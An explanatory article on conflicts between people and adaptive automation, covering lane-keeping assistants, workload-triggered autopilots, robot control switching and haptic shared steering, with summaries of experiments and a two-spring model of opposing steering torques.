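# When people and adaptive automation fight for control

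## What it means to fight an adaptive system for control

A driver on a country road sees a deep hole ahead and steers left to go round it. The car has a lane-keeping assistant, which finds the painted lines with a camera and turns the steering wheel to hold the car near the middle of the lane. As the car moves left, the assistant pushes the wheel to the right, back towards the hole. The driver pushes harder, and for a second or two the driver and the assistant are steering the car towards different places.

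People and automation fight for control when the automation, a machine doing work that a person did or could do, is set to produce one outcome and its user wants another. Most of these fights are brief, but some are grave. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes how the automation on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner kept pushing the nose down while the pilots persistently tried to take back control.

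The idea of adaptive automation grew partly out of such clashes. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces it to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that applied artificial intelligence to the cockpit. The investigators found that pilot and computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but contradicted each other. To avoid this, they asked who should do which task, and then why any task should be permanently assigned to either one.

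### Who makes the change

Automation is adaptive when it changes its own behaviour, or its share of the work, in response to the situation or the user's state. It is adaptable when only the user can make such changes. Funk and Miller (2001), in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, take these terms from Reinhard Oppermann and describe the drawback of each kind of system. People use only a small fraction of an adaptable system's settings because changing them is work. An adaptive system saves users that work but is less predictable, and it may do something they didn't expect or want even when its choice is technically right.

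O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, count an operator's command as a trigger for adaptive automation, along with plant events and signs of high workload. A narrower usage, which calls systems that change at the user's command "adaptable" instead, is more helpful for studying conflict. A user who takes a task back from an adaptable system keeps it until they decide otherwise, whereas an adaptive system may take the task again a moment later.

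By this standard, the lane-keeping assistant is only weakly adaptive. It adjusts its force to the car's position without the driver asking, but the division of work stays the same. A version that steered more firmly whenever a camera detected the driver looking away would be fully adaptive.

### Sharing a task and trading it

A second distinction is whether human and computer share control, working on the same task at the same time, or trade it, working on the task at different times. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew this distinction for remotely operated underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and their terms spread to aviation and then to cars.

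In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) warn that people often use "shared control" for any machine that needs human help. A warning light does not share control, since the human alone decides and acts. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft does not share control either, because no pilot could do that part of the job. One car can combine shared and traded control. A driver may share the steering with a lane-keeping assistant while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, has taken over the pedals. Automatic emergency braking also trades control, but it does so without the driver's request and can override the driver.

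How a person and an adaptive system fight for control depends on whether they share it or trade it. In shared control, both act at once, so their forces can oppose each other directly, as on a steering wheel. In traded control, only one acts at a time, so they fight by repeatedly taking control from each other.

### Influence, override and understanding

"I lost control of it" can describe at least three different losses, and a design that guards against one may still allow another.

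| What the user may lose | Test |
|---|---|
| Influence: the user's input still changes the outcome | Vary the input while the automation is acting. Does the outcome vary with it? |
| Override: the user's input can make the automation yield | Give the command meant to stop the current action. Does the action stop, and stay stopped? |
| Understanding: the user can tell what the automation is doing and why | Interrupt and ask. Does the user's answer match what the automation is actually doing, and the reason for it? |

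Researchers can already run something close to the test for understanding in a simulator. They freeze the scene and question the person about it, which de Winter and colleagues mention as a way to measure awareness of the surroundings.

At the hole in the road, the driver has influence because pushing harder moves the car further left. The driver also has an override only if the assistant yields. An assistant that keeps pulling right for as long as the driver pushes left has not yielded, even if the driver is strong enough to overpower it.

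A remotely driven robot can show the opposite pattern, in which the operator has no influence over the steering but can still override it. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) let operators either drive a simulated robot with a joypad or click on a destination for the robot to reach on its own. While the robot drove itself, the operator could return to manual driving by pressing a button. In another condition, the researchers disabled the button, so that only the software could switch between manual and autonomous driving. The 16 participants rated this version the least demanding, at 28.9 on a standard workload questionnaire, against 33.2 when both they and the software could switch. Losing the override did little harm to these participants in a task where they and the robot had the same destination.

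People can still understand what an automated system is doing when they can no longer change it. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a level of "monitored automation" at which the pilot can watch a series of operations but cannot change them.

Funk and Miller give an example of the reverse. A driver remarks to a passenger that they need milk and decides to stop at a shop. The navigation system then instructs the driver to turn right. The driver can ignore the instruction, so influence and override are intact. But unless the display shows that the destination has changed, the driver cannot know whether the turn leads to the shop or along the old route.

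The NASA review *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) reports that automation is called "strong" when it acts on its own authority and "silent" when it gives no feedback about what it is doing. Users of a system that is strong and silent can lose both the ability to override it and their understanding of its actions.

With an adaptive system, the user may need to override both the action under way and the change in who does the work. O'Hara and Higgins treat these as separate controls. With only the first, a pilot might be able to stop a manoeuvre but not prevent the system from taking the task again. O'Hara and Higgins also point out that operators who miss a change in the division of roles will behave as though the old one still applied. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* treats manual override, such as an emergency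 stop, as only one part of deferring to people, and recommends that systems also accept human input at other levels and allow some dialogue.

### When a disagreement is a conflict of goals

A user and an automated system are in a goal conflict when their goals cannot both be achieved. The system's goal is the outcome its designers set it to bring about, and the word does not imply that the system wants or intends anything.

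A conflict over facts and a conflict over goals feel the same to the driver, but only the first would end if both parties had the same correct information. An assistant built only to follow painted lines would steer back towards the hole even if its camera had measured the hole perfectly, because its goal differs from the driver's. A more capable assistant, built to avoid holes, might steer back because it had classified this one as a shadow. It has the same goal as the driver, so better information would end the conflict.

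A malfunction is different again, because the system fails to do what its designers intended. If repairing it would end the conflict, differing goals were not the cause. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023), which analyses conflicts between human operators and automatic controllers, lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage as causes. It also distinguishes conflicts over observation, interpretation and action. A broken sensor or a slip of the hand can make a person and a machine oppose each other even when both are working towards the same result.

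People who over-rely on automation don't fight it for control. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes complacency, a general expectation that the technology will work, from automation bias, in which people rely on it without monitoring or checking what it does. A driver who trusts the assistant and lets it carry the car into the hole hasn't fought it, because the driver noticed the problem too late to object. The damage may still be worse than in a fight, and the driver's and the assistant's goals may have been just as incompatible.

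### Defining and counting conflicts

The usual definition of such a conflict comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system by feedback. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, quote it from earlier work: a conflict lasts as long as the human's input is "not consistent with the expected control input of the (intelligent) machine". Their example is a driver who takes a bend along a different line from the one the driving assistant computed. The definition suits engineers because they can record the driver's steering and compare it moment by moment with the steering the assistant's model predicts.

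This definition leaves out who is right and what causes the conflict. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* calls conflicts undesirable when the human is right and desirable when the machine is, because the machine's opposition may then warn or correct the operator. The framework also lists five possible sources of conflict (intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and the execution of the action). Of these, only a difference of intent is clearly a goal conflict.

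A definition based on control inputs can also miss surrender. A driver who gives up and lets the wheel turn may produce exactly the input that the assistant's model predicts, so the measured conflict ends even though the hole is still there. Matthews and colleagues object that such a definition may miss disputes over judgement, in which an artificial system reaches its own conclusion and can give reasons for it.

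"Fighting for control" is mostly a plain description, but roboticists have a narrower term, "conflict for control", for something they count. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a situation in which the operator and the robot's software both try aggressively to take control, and so repeatedly override each other. In the study, 13 people each drove a simulated robot through a disaster site twice. One run used a switcher designed by Chiou and colleagues, which changes who drives when the robot's progress falls too far behind that of an automatic planner. The other used an extended version that also estimated whether the operator was looking at the screen and whether they were exploring something.

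The experimenters noted an average of 9.92 conflicts per run with the original switcher and 4.77 with the extended one. The participants, who spoke up whenever they felt a conflict, reported 9.00 and 3.85. Both counts depend on someone's judgement of what a conflict looks or feels like, so they are better for comparing two designs within one experiment than for comparing experiments. Average collisions per run fell from 1.23 to 0.23. Panagopoulos and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the drop in conflicts, which participants who crashed also blamed. But the extended switcher also took over from operators who looked away while the robot was moving, and this alone could have prevented some collisions.

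In the earlier simulation by Chiou and colleagues, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of control in an average run. In the disaster site, the same basic design made 11.62 of 28.15. People in the earlier simulation drove from one end of an arena to the other and back, so operator and planner had the same destination. The later participants had to stop and search for points of interest, and software that measures progress towards a destination can register such a search as bad driving. The arenas and participants also differed, so the comparison proves nothing on its own, but it fits the view that two controllers can share control with little conflict until their immediate goals diverge, even when they have the same mission.

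### The warning about the pilot's authority

In 1994 the aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods objected to adaptive automation itself, in a passage Prinzel quotes. They argued that automation designed around the technology had already reduced people's involvement in their tasks and so weakened their grasp of the situation, which is dangerous where risks are high and conditions change quickly. They thought that, at its stage of development then, automation that adapts itself was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to meet their responsibility for flight safety.

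The argument for giving pilots authority over the automation is that they are responsible for the safety of the flight, and can hardly be held responsible if a machine may redistribute the work without their agreement. The opposing argument, which Prinzel takes from the engineer William Rouse, is that an overloaded pilot is badly placed to notice the need for help and arrange it, so the aid will often have to redistribute the work itself.

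Even before the warning, Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that most designers favoured a compromise in which the system asks for the pilot's consent unless a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Asking for consent protects the pilot's authority, but each request adds to the workload the system is meant to reduce.

Billings and Woods were giving a professional judgement about design, and later experiments bear on only part of it. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation, which counts against the fear that people would lose track of what is happening. However, most of those studies used students with very limited experience, and task performance doesn't measure authority. On authority, O'Hara and Higgins cite a suggestion by Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan that operators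 may accept a machine that does what they cannot do or have failed to do, but be reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

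## How an adaptive system comes to act against its user

Designers mostly build adaptive systems to help their users, by taking work from people who have too much and returning it when they can cope. Conflict between the system and its user starts in the steps between measuring the user and moving a task. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes those steps as a cycle. Sensors collect data, software turns the data into an assessment of the user and the situation, a component called the adaptations manager selects a change, and the automation and its displays carry the change out. The sensors then measure the user again, under conditions the change has altered.

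In a hypothetical case, a pilot descending through cloud in freezing weather suspects that ice is building up on the wings. The pilot has chosen to fly by hand because a change in the feel of the controls could be the first sign of ice. But the autopilot takes over automatically when a headset that measures the brain's electrical activity registers high mental workload. Radio calls and a fuel problem push the reading past its limit, and the autopilot takes the controls.

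### From measurement to takeover

An adaptive system's reading of its user may be unreliable. Bodily signals can rise and fall within seconds, and Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow warn in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context* that switching automation on and off in step with them can severely disrupt the user's work. To steady the reading, their Honeywell prototype for soldiers on foot combined several signals, including brain activity, skin response, heartbeat and pupil size, and used whichever classification came up most often over a set period. A longer period makes the reading steadier but delays the help.

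In the cloud, though, the headset correctly detects that the pilot's workload is high. The mistake is inferring that the pilot needs relief. Miller and Dorneich (2006) point out in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that some tasks naturally bring agitation and heavy thinking, so keeping the load even may be the wrong aim. A wrong inference can also produce the wrong kind of help. Feigh and colleagues describe a system that, when an engine has failed, shows the pilot inessential weather updates instead of nearby places to land.

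Even when the system correctly infers that the pilot needs relief, it must still choose which task to take over. Feigh and colleagues describe a system that moves the less important tasks to automation so that the user can concentrate on the most important one, which requires ranking the tasks. A designer might well include flying by hand among the tasks to automate, since an autopilot does it competently, while this pilot would rather give up the radio. The autopilot's rule is to reduce the workload by taking over the flying, but the pilot can't feel for ice without flying by hand.

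The transfer itself creates work, because the person and the machine have to coordinate it. It also has to end at some point. Feigh and colleagues note that earlier discussions focused mainly on what should start an adaptation and less on how long it should last or what should stop it, even though unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

Finally, the user has to know when the system has changed what it is doing. O'Hara and Higgins cite research in which operators often did not know that an automated system had changed mode. A pilot who missed the takeover might conclude from the steady controls that the wings were clear. The Honeywell prototype showed an icon while it held back messages and pulsed a belt around the soldier's waist while it gave directions. Signals like these help the user understand what the system is doing, but they do not let the user refuse it.

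### What sets off a change

The headset is one of five kinds of trigger that Parasuraman and colleagues listed in 1992. Each tends towards a different error.

| Trigger | What starts the change | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something happens that designers expect to raise the demands on the user, such as an emergency | The system steps in although this user is coping, or stays out when an unlisted problem overwhelms them |
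| Measured performance | The user's results fall below a set standard | A deliberate departure from the standard counts as failure |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity, heart rate or another bodily measure crosses a limit | Effort that the user has chosen counts as overload |
| Model of the operator | The user's actions fit a stored pattern, or depart from the expected one | A plan that is missing from the model passes for a different plan or a mistake |
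| Hybrid | A combination of these signs crosses a limit | Help comes late, or never, if the rule demands several signs and only one appears |

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, argue against performance triggers, and their reasoning applies well beyond the cockpit. Military pilots are on board largely to deal with what nobody foresaw, so designers can't specify in advance every goal a pilot might sensibly pursue. Without that specification, software can't judge whether a pilot is flying efficiently. Scallen and colleagues accept fixed protections, such as one against hitting the ground, but oppose moment-to-moment exchanges of tasks based on performance alone.

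They preferred a hybrid that combines the pilot's performance and state with information about the aircraft. According to Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*, some recent hybrids switch only when performance has dropped and workload is high. Such a system would not switch when a pilot departs from the standard on purpose and workload is low, but it would still switch on the busy pilot in the cloud if that pilot's performance also dropped a little.

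### Why control may pass back and forth

Suppose that the radio and the fuel problem put the pilot's measured workload at 50 points, that flying by hand adds 30, and that the autopilot takes over above 70. A pilot doing all three is at 80, so the autopilot starts flying and the reading drops to 50. If the rule returns the task whenever the reading is below 70, the pilot gets the controls back, the reading climbs to 80 and the autopilot takes over again. The controls switch back and forth while the weather, the radio and the fuel problem stay the same, because each takeover lowers the workload that triggered it.

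Scallen and colleagues foresaw this loop and added that regaining manual control is itself demanding, so the effort may be enough to trigger the next takeover. They thought the resulting oscillation could become uncontrollable, or so distracting that the pilot would turn the system off. Resisting a takeover may also keep the loop going, because pressing the disconnect button and checking who is flying are extra work, and a workload sensor can't separate that strain from the strain of the flight.

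A similar thing happens without any feedback when a measure hovers near its limit. O'Hara and Higgins describe performance that drifts above and below the set point every few seconds, so the division of work keeps changing too.

One remedy is to set the limit for returning the task lower than the limit for taking it over. In the example, the autopilot takes over when the workload exceeds 70. Flying adds 30, so the autopilot must not return the task until the pilot's other work has fallen to 40. In general, the gap between the limits has to be at least as large as the load the task adds. This stops the cycle, but if the other work stays at 50, the pilot never gets the controls back.

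Mathan and colleagues worried about the opposite danger, that the system would return a task when the user's workload reading fell, even if the situation was still too hard for them. They therefore used progress on the task, instead of the user's reading, to decide when each kind of help should end. The message scheduler stayed on until the soldier reported catching up on the postponed messages, and the navigation cues continued until the soldier reached the destination. This is clearly better than a workload limit for a user who wants the help. But under a rule such as "until the fuel problem is solved", the pilot could lose the feel of the controls for as long as the ice matters.

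Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum time during which the system may neither take nor give up a particular task. On its own, this limit only slows the cycle. It would help the pilot more if it applied only to the autopilot, so that a pilot who took back the controls could count on keeping them for a while.

### What short cycles cost

Scallen and colleagues tested how rapid switching affects people by putting six pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours, in a simulated cockpit with three tasks. The pilots used a stick to hold a drifting cursor on a target, kept two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched for lights and gauges that went out of range. Only the cursor task alternated between automatic and manual control. It switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and had three levels of difficulty, and the pilots flew each of the nine combinations for five minutes.

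The pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, and significantly better than with the 60-second one. Scallen and colleagues had expected the reverse. The pilots tended to report more time pressure and mental effort with short cycles, though these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the five who completed the final questionnaire said they could not track at their best immediately after getting the task back.

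The published summary concludes that very short cycles disrupt performance, which fits the pilots' comments better than their scores. But the scores don't show that switching is harmless. Manual and automatic periods were always equally long, so a pilot on the short cycle had to track for only 15 seconds at a time. When Scallen and colleagues compared only the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, the short cycle's advantage disappeared. Pilots evidently did worse on the longer cycles because errors built up as manual tracking went on. In those first 15 seconds, they also tended to manage the fuel less well when the tracking was hard, which suggests that taking back one task can draw attention from another.

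A timer triggered the handovers in this experiment, regardless of what the pilots did or felt. The experiment therefore measured the harm from frequent handovers without the feedback that might cause them, and without anyone trying to keep a task.

### Brain signals compared with a button

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, did close the loop. They recorded students' brain activity while the students tracked a moving circle, managed fuel and watched for failures in an automatic monitoring system. Every two seconds, software computed an index of engagement from the previous 20 seconds:

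engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the power of the brain signal in three frequency bands, and a higher index means the person is more engaged. The software switched the tracking task between manual and automatic to return each person's engagement towards the level measured during their practice.

Each of these students had a counterpart in a control group, who received the same switches at the same moments but whose own brain signals had no effect. If it helps to time the switches to a person's own brain signals, the counterparts should have done worse. Among the 36 people analysed, the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or reported workload. However, a questionnaire suggested that some people were prone to complacency about automation. They knew less about the state of the displays than less complacency-prone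 people did when the switches followed someone else's brain signals, but not when the switches followed their own. So the timing affected some people's awareness, but this small experiment found no general benefit from fitting it to the individual.

The automatic periods lasted ten seconds on average, shorter than any that Scallen and colleagues had tried. The system was meant to switch control back and forth to some extent, because it corrected engagement that was either too high or too low. Still, control can switch this quickly when the trigger is a signal that the switch itself affects.

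In a second experiment, again with 36 people analysed, students pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. Their counterparts received the same periods of help without asking. The students with the button reported a higher workload on a standard questionnaire (73.5 against 60.5), and their fuel-management error was 43% larger. Deciding when to ask for help had become one more task. Most students with the button used the automation only about 7% of the time.

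Bailey and colleagues compared the students who had the button with those whose brain signals controlled the switching. Reported workload was 20.3% lower in the brain-controlled group, while performance did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that system-initiated changes have an advantage, since they spare people the effort of managing the automation themselves. But the button was a crude alternative, because each press automated the tracking for exactly ten seconds. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a longer period, or one that users set, might have worked better. The tracking task was also dull, and the students had no particular reason to keep control of it, whereas the pilot looking for ice did have a reason to keep control.

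The Honeywell prototype produced larger gains in performance. Thirteen experienced video-game players carried out simulated raids with and without its help. With the message scheduler they answered twice as many messages, and with the navigation cues they ran into a third as many ambushes. Again, the system helped players do what they were already trying to do. Mathan and colleagues also tested their design measures as a package, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rules for ending help.

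### Letting the crew correct the estimate

When a user overrides a takeover, the estimate that led to it stays the same and may soon lead to another. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million research program for a future attack and scout helicopter, gave crews access to the system's estimate. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how it worked.

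Before take-off, the developers' software stored the mission as a network of tasks. In flight, a component called the Crew Intent Estimator compared the crew's actions and outside events with that network to determine whether the crew was following the plan. For example, no sensor on board could detect small-arms fire, but the estimator could infer that the helicopter had met an enemy if the pilot began to manoeuvre evasively, swing the weapons round and use the radio. The system then replaced navigation symbols on the displays with information about the threat and reassessed who should do each task.

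The crew could see the result on four small illuminated buttons on each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons showed the inferred phase of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the automation. A pilot could press a button to replace an inferred task with the right one. Miller and Dorneich explain that the crew could in effect tell the system that they did not intend to attack and did not want help with attacking. This corrected the system's inference, whereas closing an unwanted weapons page would have left the system set to help with an attack.

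The crew could also limit the changes in advance, because the system chose only among divisions of work that the pilots had approved. For example, the pilots might allow it to assign a report on the enemy to the copilot, to automation with the copilot's approval, or to automation alone, and mark one of these as strongly preferred.

For the pilot in the cloud, the approved list would be more useful than the buttons, because the workload estimate is already correct. The pilot needs a way to keep flying manually however high the workload goes, and leaving automatic flying off the list provides one. But the pilot has to foresee the need, or find time to change the list in the middle of a difficult descent.

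Associate systems of this kind went through simulator trials and, in the Army's program, more than 90 test flights. Looking back on them, Miller and Dorneich warn developers against relying too heavily on inferences about the user's state or intentions, because highly trained people in dangerous situations resent losing control and will resist it. They consider an off switch a coarse remedy. They also want the system to ask permission, announce changes before and after making them, and let the user return quickly to the previous display. These are two developers' opinions rather than experimental results, though Miller had worked on such systems for 17 years by then.

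### What the recent reviews measured

Recent evidence from aviation is thin. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, narrowed 2,555 records from the previous decade to 133 articles. Only 13 of these applied adaptive automation, and most of the 133 were reviews, design specifications or discussions of principle.

The review's search paired terms such as "adaptive automation" and "automation handoff" with workload, fatigue or situational awareness. It did not look for disagreement or override as outcomes, and its summaries mostly concern workload, performance, awareness and the usability of displays. A 2016 study by Sadler and colleagues comes closer to those outcomes, because it examined how far pilots trusted and agreed with a NASA flight planner. It found that explanations increased trust. But the planner gave recommendations,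 so pilots who disagreed did not have to take a task back from it. Vogl and colleagues sensibly recommend that pilots always be able to intervene manually, though the evidence they reviewed barely tests this.

Johnson pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. On average, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved trust by about 0.40, task performance by about 0.35, and safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30. The gains were largest when the system adapted to the user's state, and smallest and least consistent when it adapted to performance. Johnson suggests that operators may worry that the system will take over when they falter, or resent it for stepping in over a small error they could have corrected themselves.

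These averages are approximate, and the paper does not list the results of the individual studies. It also counts changes that users made themselves as adaptive, so the averages can't isolate what happens when the system makes the change. Johnson also cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues that complicate the result of Bailey and colleagues. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident, while performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

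The fifth outcome Johnson examined was learning, which few studies had measured. None of the five outcomes was disagreement between user and system. A system could count as a success in either review by lowering its users' average workload, even if it regularly took over the task they most wanted to keep. To detect that, experimenters would have to give people a reason to keep a task, then record how often they tried to take it back and how long they held it. Neither review reports these figures.

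## Opposing forces on a shared steering wheel

A driver and an automated system can share control of a car's steering through a motor on the wheel. The driver feels the motor through their hands and can go along with it or override it. Engineers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch). *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) describes an early form of it.

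A driver can override such a system to varying degrees. How closely the car follows the driver's intended path, and how much effort that takes, depend on how firmly the driver and the automation each hold the wheel.

### Two springs on one wheel

The driver and the automation can be pictured as each pulling the wheel through a spring. The driver's spring pulls towards the angle the driver wants, θh, and the automation's towards the angle its software has computed, θa. Each spring's stiffness, Kh or Ka, is the torque, or turning force, with which it pulls for every radian (about 57 degrees) between the wheel and the preferred angle. Drivers stiffen their spring by tensing their arms, while the automation's stiffness is a software setting.

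If nothing else turns the wheel, it comes to rest at the angle θ where the two pulls are equal, so that Kh × (θh − θ) = Ka × (θ − θa). Solving for θ gives:

θ = (Kh × θh + Ka × θa) / (Kh + Ka)

At that angle, each side holds the same torque against the other:

torque = [Kh × Ka / (Kh + Ka)] × (θh − θa)

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The driver wants to pass it on the left, with the wheel at +0.2 radians, and the automation is steering to pass it on the right, at −0.2. The table shows what happens as each side stiffens in turn. The numbers are illustrative.

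| Driver's stiffness (Nm/rad) | Automation's stiffness (Nm/rad) | Resting angle of the wheel | Torque held by each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | +0.1 rad (left) | 0.6 Nm |
| 6 | 6 | 0 (straight ahead) | 1.2 Nm |
| 18 | 6 | +0.1 rad (left) | 1.8 Nm |
| 18 | 18 | 0 (straight ahead) | 3.6 Nm |

At first the driver gets half the steering they want. When the automation raises its stiffness to 6, the wheel straightens and the car heads for the obstacle that both sides were steering to avoid. To get back to the original angle, the driver has to triple their stiffness and hold three times the original torque. If the automation then matches the driver's stiffness, the car heads for the obstacle again, with both sides pushing harder than before.

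Only the ratio of the two stiffnesses affects where the wheel rests. Doubling both leaves the angle unchanged and doubles the torque, so if the driver and the automation keep matching each other's increases, neither gains anything from the extra effort. Either side can end the contest by giving way. If the driver lets go, the torque falls to zero, the wheel turns to −0.2 and the car passes on the right.

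The model leaves out the wheel's inertia and friction, the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, and the driver's reaction time and limited strength. It also treats both preferred angles as constant. On a real road they change as the car moves, and if the assistant corrects the car's position, its preferred angle increases the further the car strays from its path. A real wheel would therefore pass through these angles without settling at them.

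Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), at Delft University of Technology, use a more complete version of the same idea in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*. They define the level of haptic authority as the stiffness of a virtual spring around the automation's target angle. They simulated a driver who made the same steering movements as the automation but five seconds later, so that the two alternately conflicted and matched. During conflicts, a higher level of authority moved the wheel towards the automation's angle. When the simulated driver also stiffened, this shift disappeared, but the conflict torque, which the driver and automation exert against each other, increased.

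When the driver and the automation agreed, the level of authority affected neither the angle nor the torques. So a driver might use an assistant for weeks without learning how firmly it will hold the wheel when they disagree.

### Four ways to disagree about steering

| Type of conflict | Example | What happens if the car takes a middle course |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Both sides will overtake the car in front, but the driver wants to move out sooner | The car moves out at a time between the two, usually without harm |
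| Size | Both turn into a bend, but the automation cuts the corner more | The car takes a line between two acceptable ones |
| Direction | Just before a bend, the driver edges outwards while the automation already turns in | The car enters the bend slightly off both lines |
| Opposite intent | The driver steers to the left of an obstacle and the automation to the right | The car may hit the obstacle |

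In the first three types, the driver and automation carry out the same plan in different ways, so averaging their efforts at the wheel often gives a tolerable result. With opposite intent, both are trying to avoid the obstacle but on opposite sides, so their immediate goals are incompatible and the average may be worse than either choice. A timing conflict can be just as serious for a few seconds if the driver must change lanes now and the automation is still holding the old lane.

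Experimenters cannot record intentions directly, so they infer most conflicts from the torques on the steering wheel. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, count a conflict whenever driver and automation push in opposite directions. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, multiply the opposing torques, which gives hard opposition more weight, and apply a threshold of 0.2 Nm to exclude trivial contact. Labrujere (2020), in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback*, adds up the difference between the two torques over an overtaking manoeuvre and also compares the car's path with the one the automation was following.

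The amount of conflict a study finds depends heavily on how it measures conflict. Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, counted opposing torques as conflict and found that drivers spent about 68% of their time on straight roads in conflict, because any steering away from the exact centre of the lane qualified. In narrow bends the figure was below 1%. Labrujere's measure has a different weakness, since it rises even when the driver and the automation push the same way but one pushes harder. None of these torque measures can detect a driver who has given up.

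### Making the guidance fit the driver

In the two-spring model, the torque is proportional to the difference between the two preferred angles, so making the automation steer more like its driver should reduce it. Boink and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Reducing Conflicts Between Driver and Haptic Shared Control*, fitted the guidance to individual drivers, but this did not reduce steering torque by a relevant amount. Later evidence is more favourable. Labrujere cites work in which individual guidance reduced conflicts in bends, and *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* concludes that building a model of the driver into the controller helps, though most of the tests it covers were in simulators.

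Scholtens and colleagues changed the structure of the controller as well as its path. Their older controller aimed for the centre of the lane 0.7 seconds ahead and pushed in proportion to the error it predicted. Its designers could not adjust the path without also changing the forces. The new one follows a design philosophy called the Four-Design-Choice-Architecture, which separates four settings:

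- the path that the automation follows, ideally one that a human driver would choose
- the strength with which it corrects departures from that path
- the share of the steering for a bend that it supplies in advance, even when the car is exactly on the path
- the level of haptic authority

Sixteen drivers aged 23 to 28 first drove a simulated road by hand, and the researchers fitted a path to their average steering. The drivers then drove with the new controller, with the old one and with no help. The car travelled at a fixed 24 metres per second (about 86 km/h) through five left and five right bends. Neither controller added stiffness to the wheel, so lower stiffness cannot explain the results.

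With the new controller, conflicts occurred 2.3 times less often than with the old one. Drivers used 3.2 times less torque than with the old controller and 2.8 times less than when they drove unaided. Scholtens and colleagues take the low torque as a sign that drivers accepted the help, but the drivers did not rate the new controller significantly higher than the old one or than driving by hand. The new controller also did part of the turning itself, so a driver who merely let it steer would have produced low torque and few conflicts.

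Left-hand bends unexpectedly produced fewer conflicts than right-hand ones, even though the fitted path matched the drivers' average less closely there (to within 0.17 metres, compared with 0.04 metres in right-hand bends). Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the less accurate path happened to let drivers begin cutting the corner as they entered the bend, and that they then accepted a line through the rest of it that was not their usual one. If they are right, the direction of the automation's first push matters more than its average accuracy, which might help explain why an individually fitted path can disappoint.

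### Stiffening near the edge of the lane

Giving the automation a fixed level of authority is a compromise. Stiff guidance generally keeps a car closer to the chosen path, but most drivers are content to be roughly in the middle of the lane and resent forceful corrections when nothing is wrong. Adaptive authority is meant to avoid this compromise by keeping the guidance soft while the car is safe and stiffening it when the car is not.

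The conflict depends heavily on what determines the automation's stiffness. Zwaan describes an earlier controller by Abbink and Mulder that stiffened as the car moved away from the automation's path, which enlarged the conflicts. Even at constant stiffness, the torque between the two springs grows with the disagreement. If the automation's stiffness also grows, the torque rises faster than the disagreement does.

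Zwaan and colleagues used time to lane crossing instead, which is roughly how many seconds the car would take to cross a lane line if it continued on its present course. Above two seconds, the automation added no stiffness. Below that, for a time to lane crossing of t seconds, the level of authority was:

stiffness = Kmin + Kadd × [1 + cos(π × (t + 2) / 4)]

Kmin was the ordinary stiffness of the simulator's wheel, 0.0085 Nm per degree (about 0.5 Nm per radian), and Kadd was twice that, so the stiffness reached three times its normal value at the lane line. The increase was gradual at first, and with one second left the controller had added only 29% of the extra stiffness. Zwaan chose a smooth curve because an earlier assistant, which switched on at a fixed distance from the middle of the lane, had made the steering oscillate around that point. A workload limit can make an autopilot switch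 on and off repeatedly for much the same reason.

One version stiffened the wheel in both directions when the car neared either line. The other, asymmetric version resisted only steering towards the nearer line, so the driver could easily steer away from it. Fourteen people drove with each version, with a permanently soft assistant, with a permanently stiff one, and without assistance. The simulated road was 7.3 kilometres long, and its lanes alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide.

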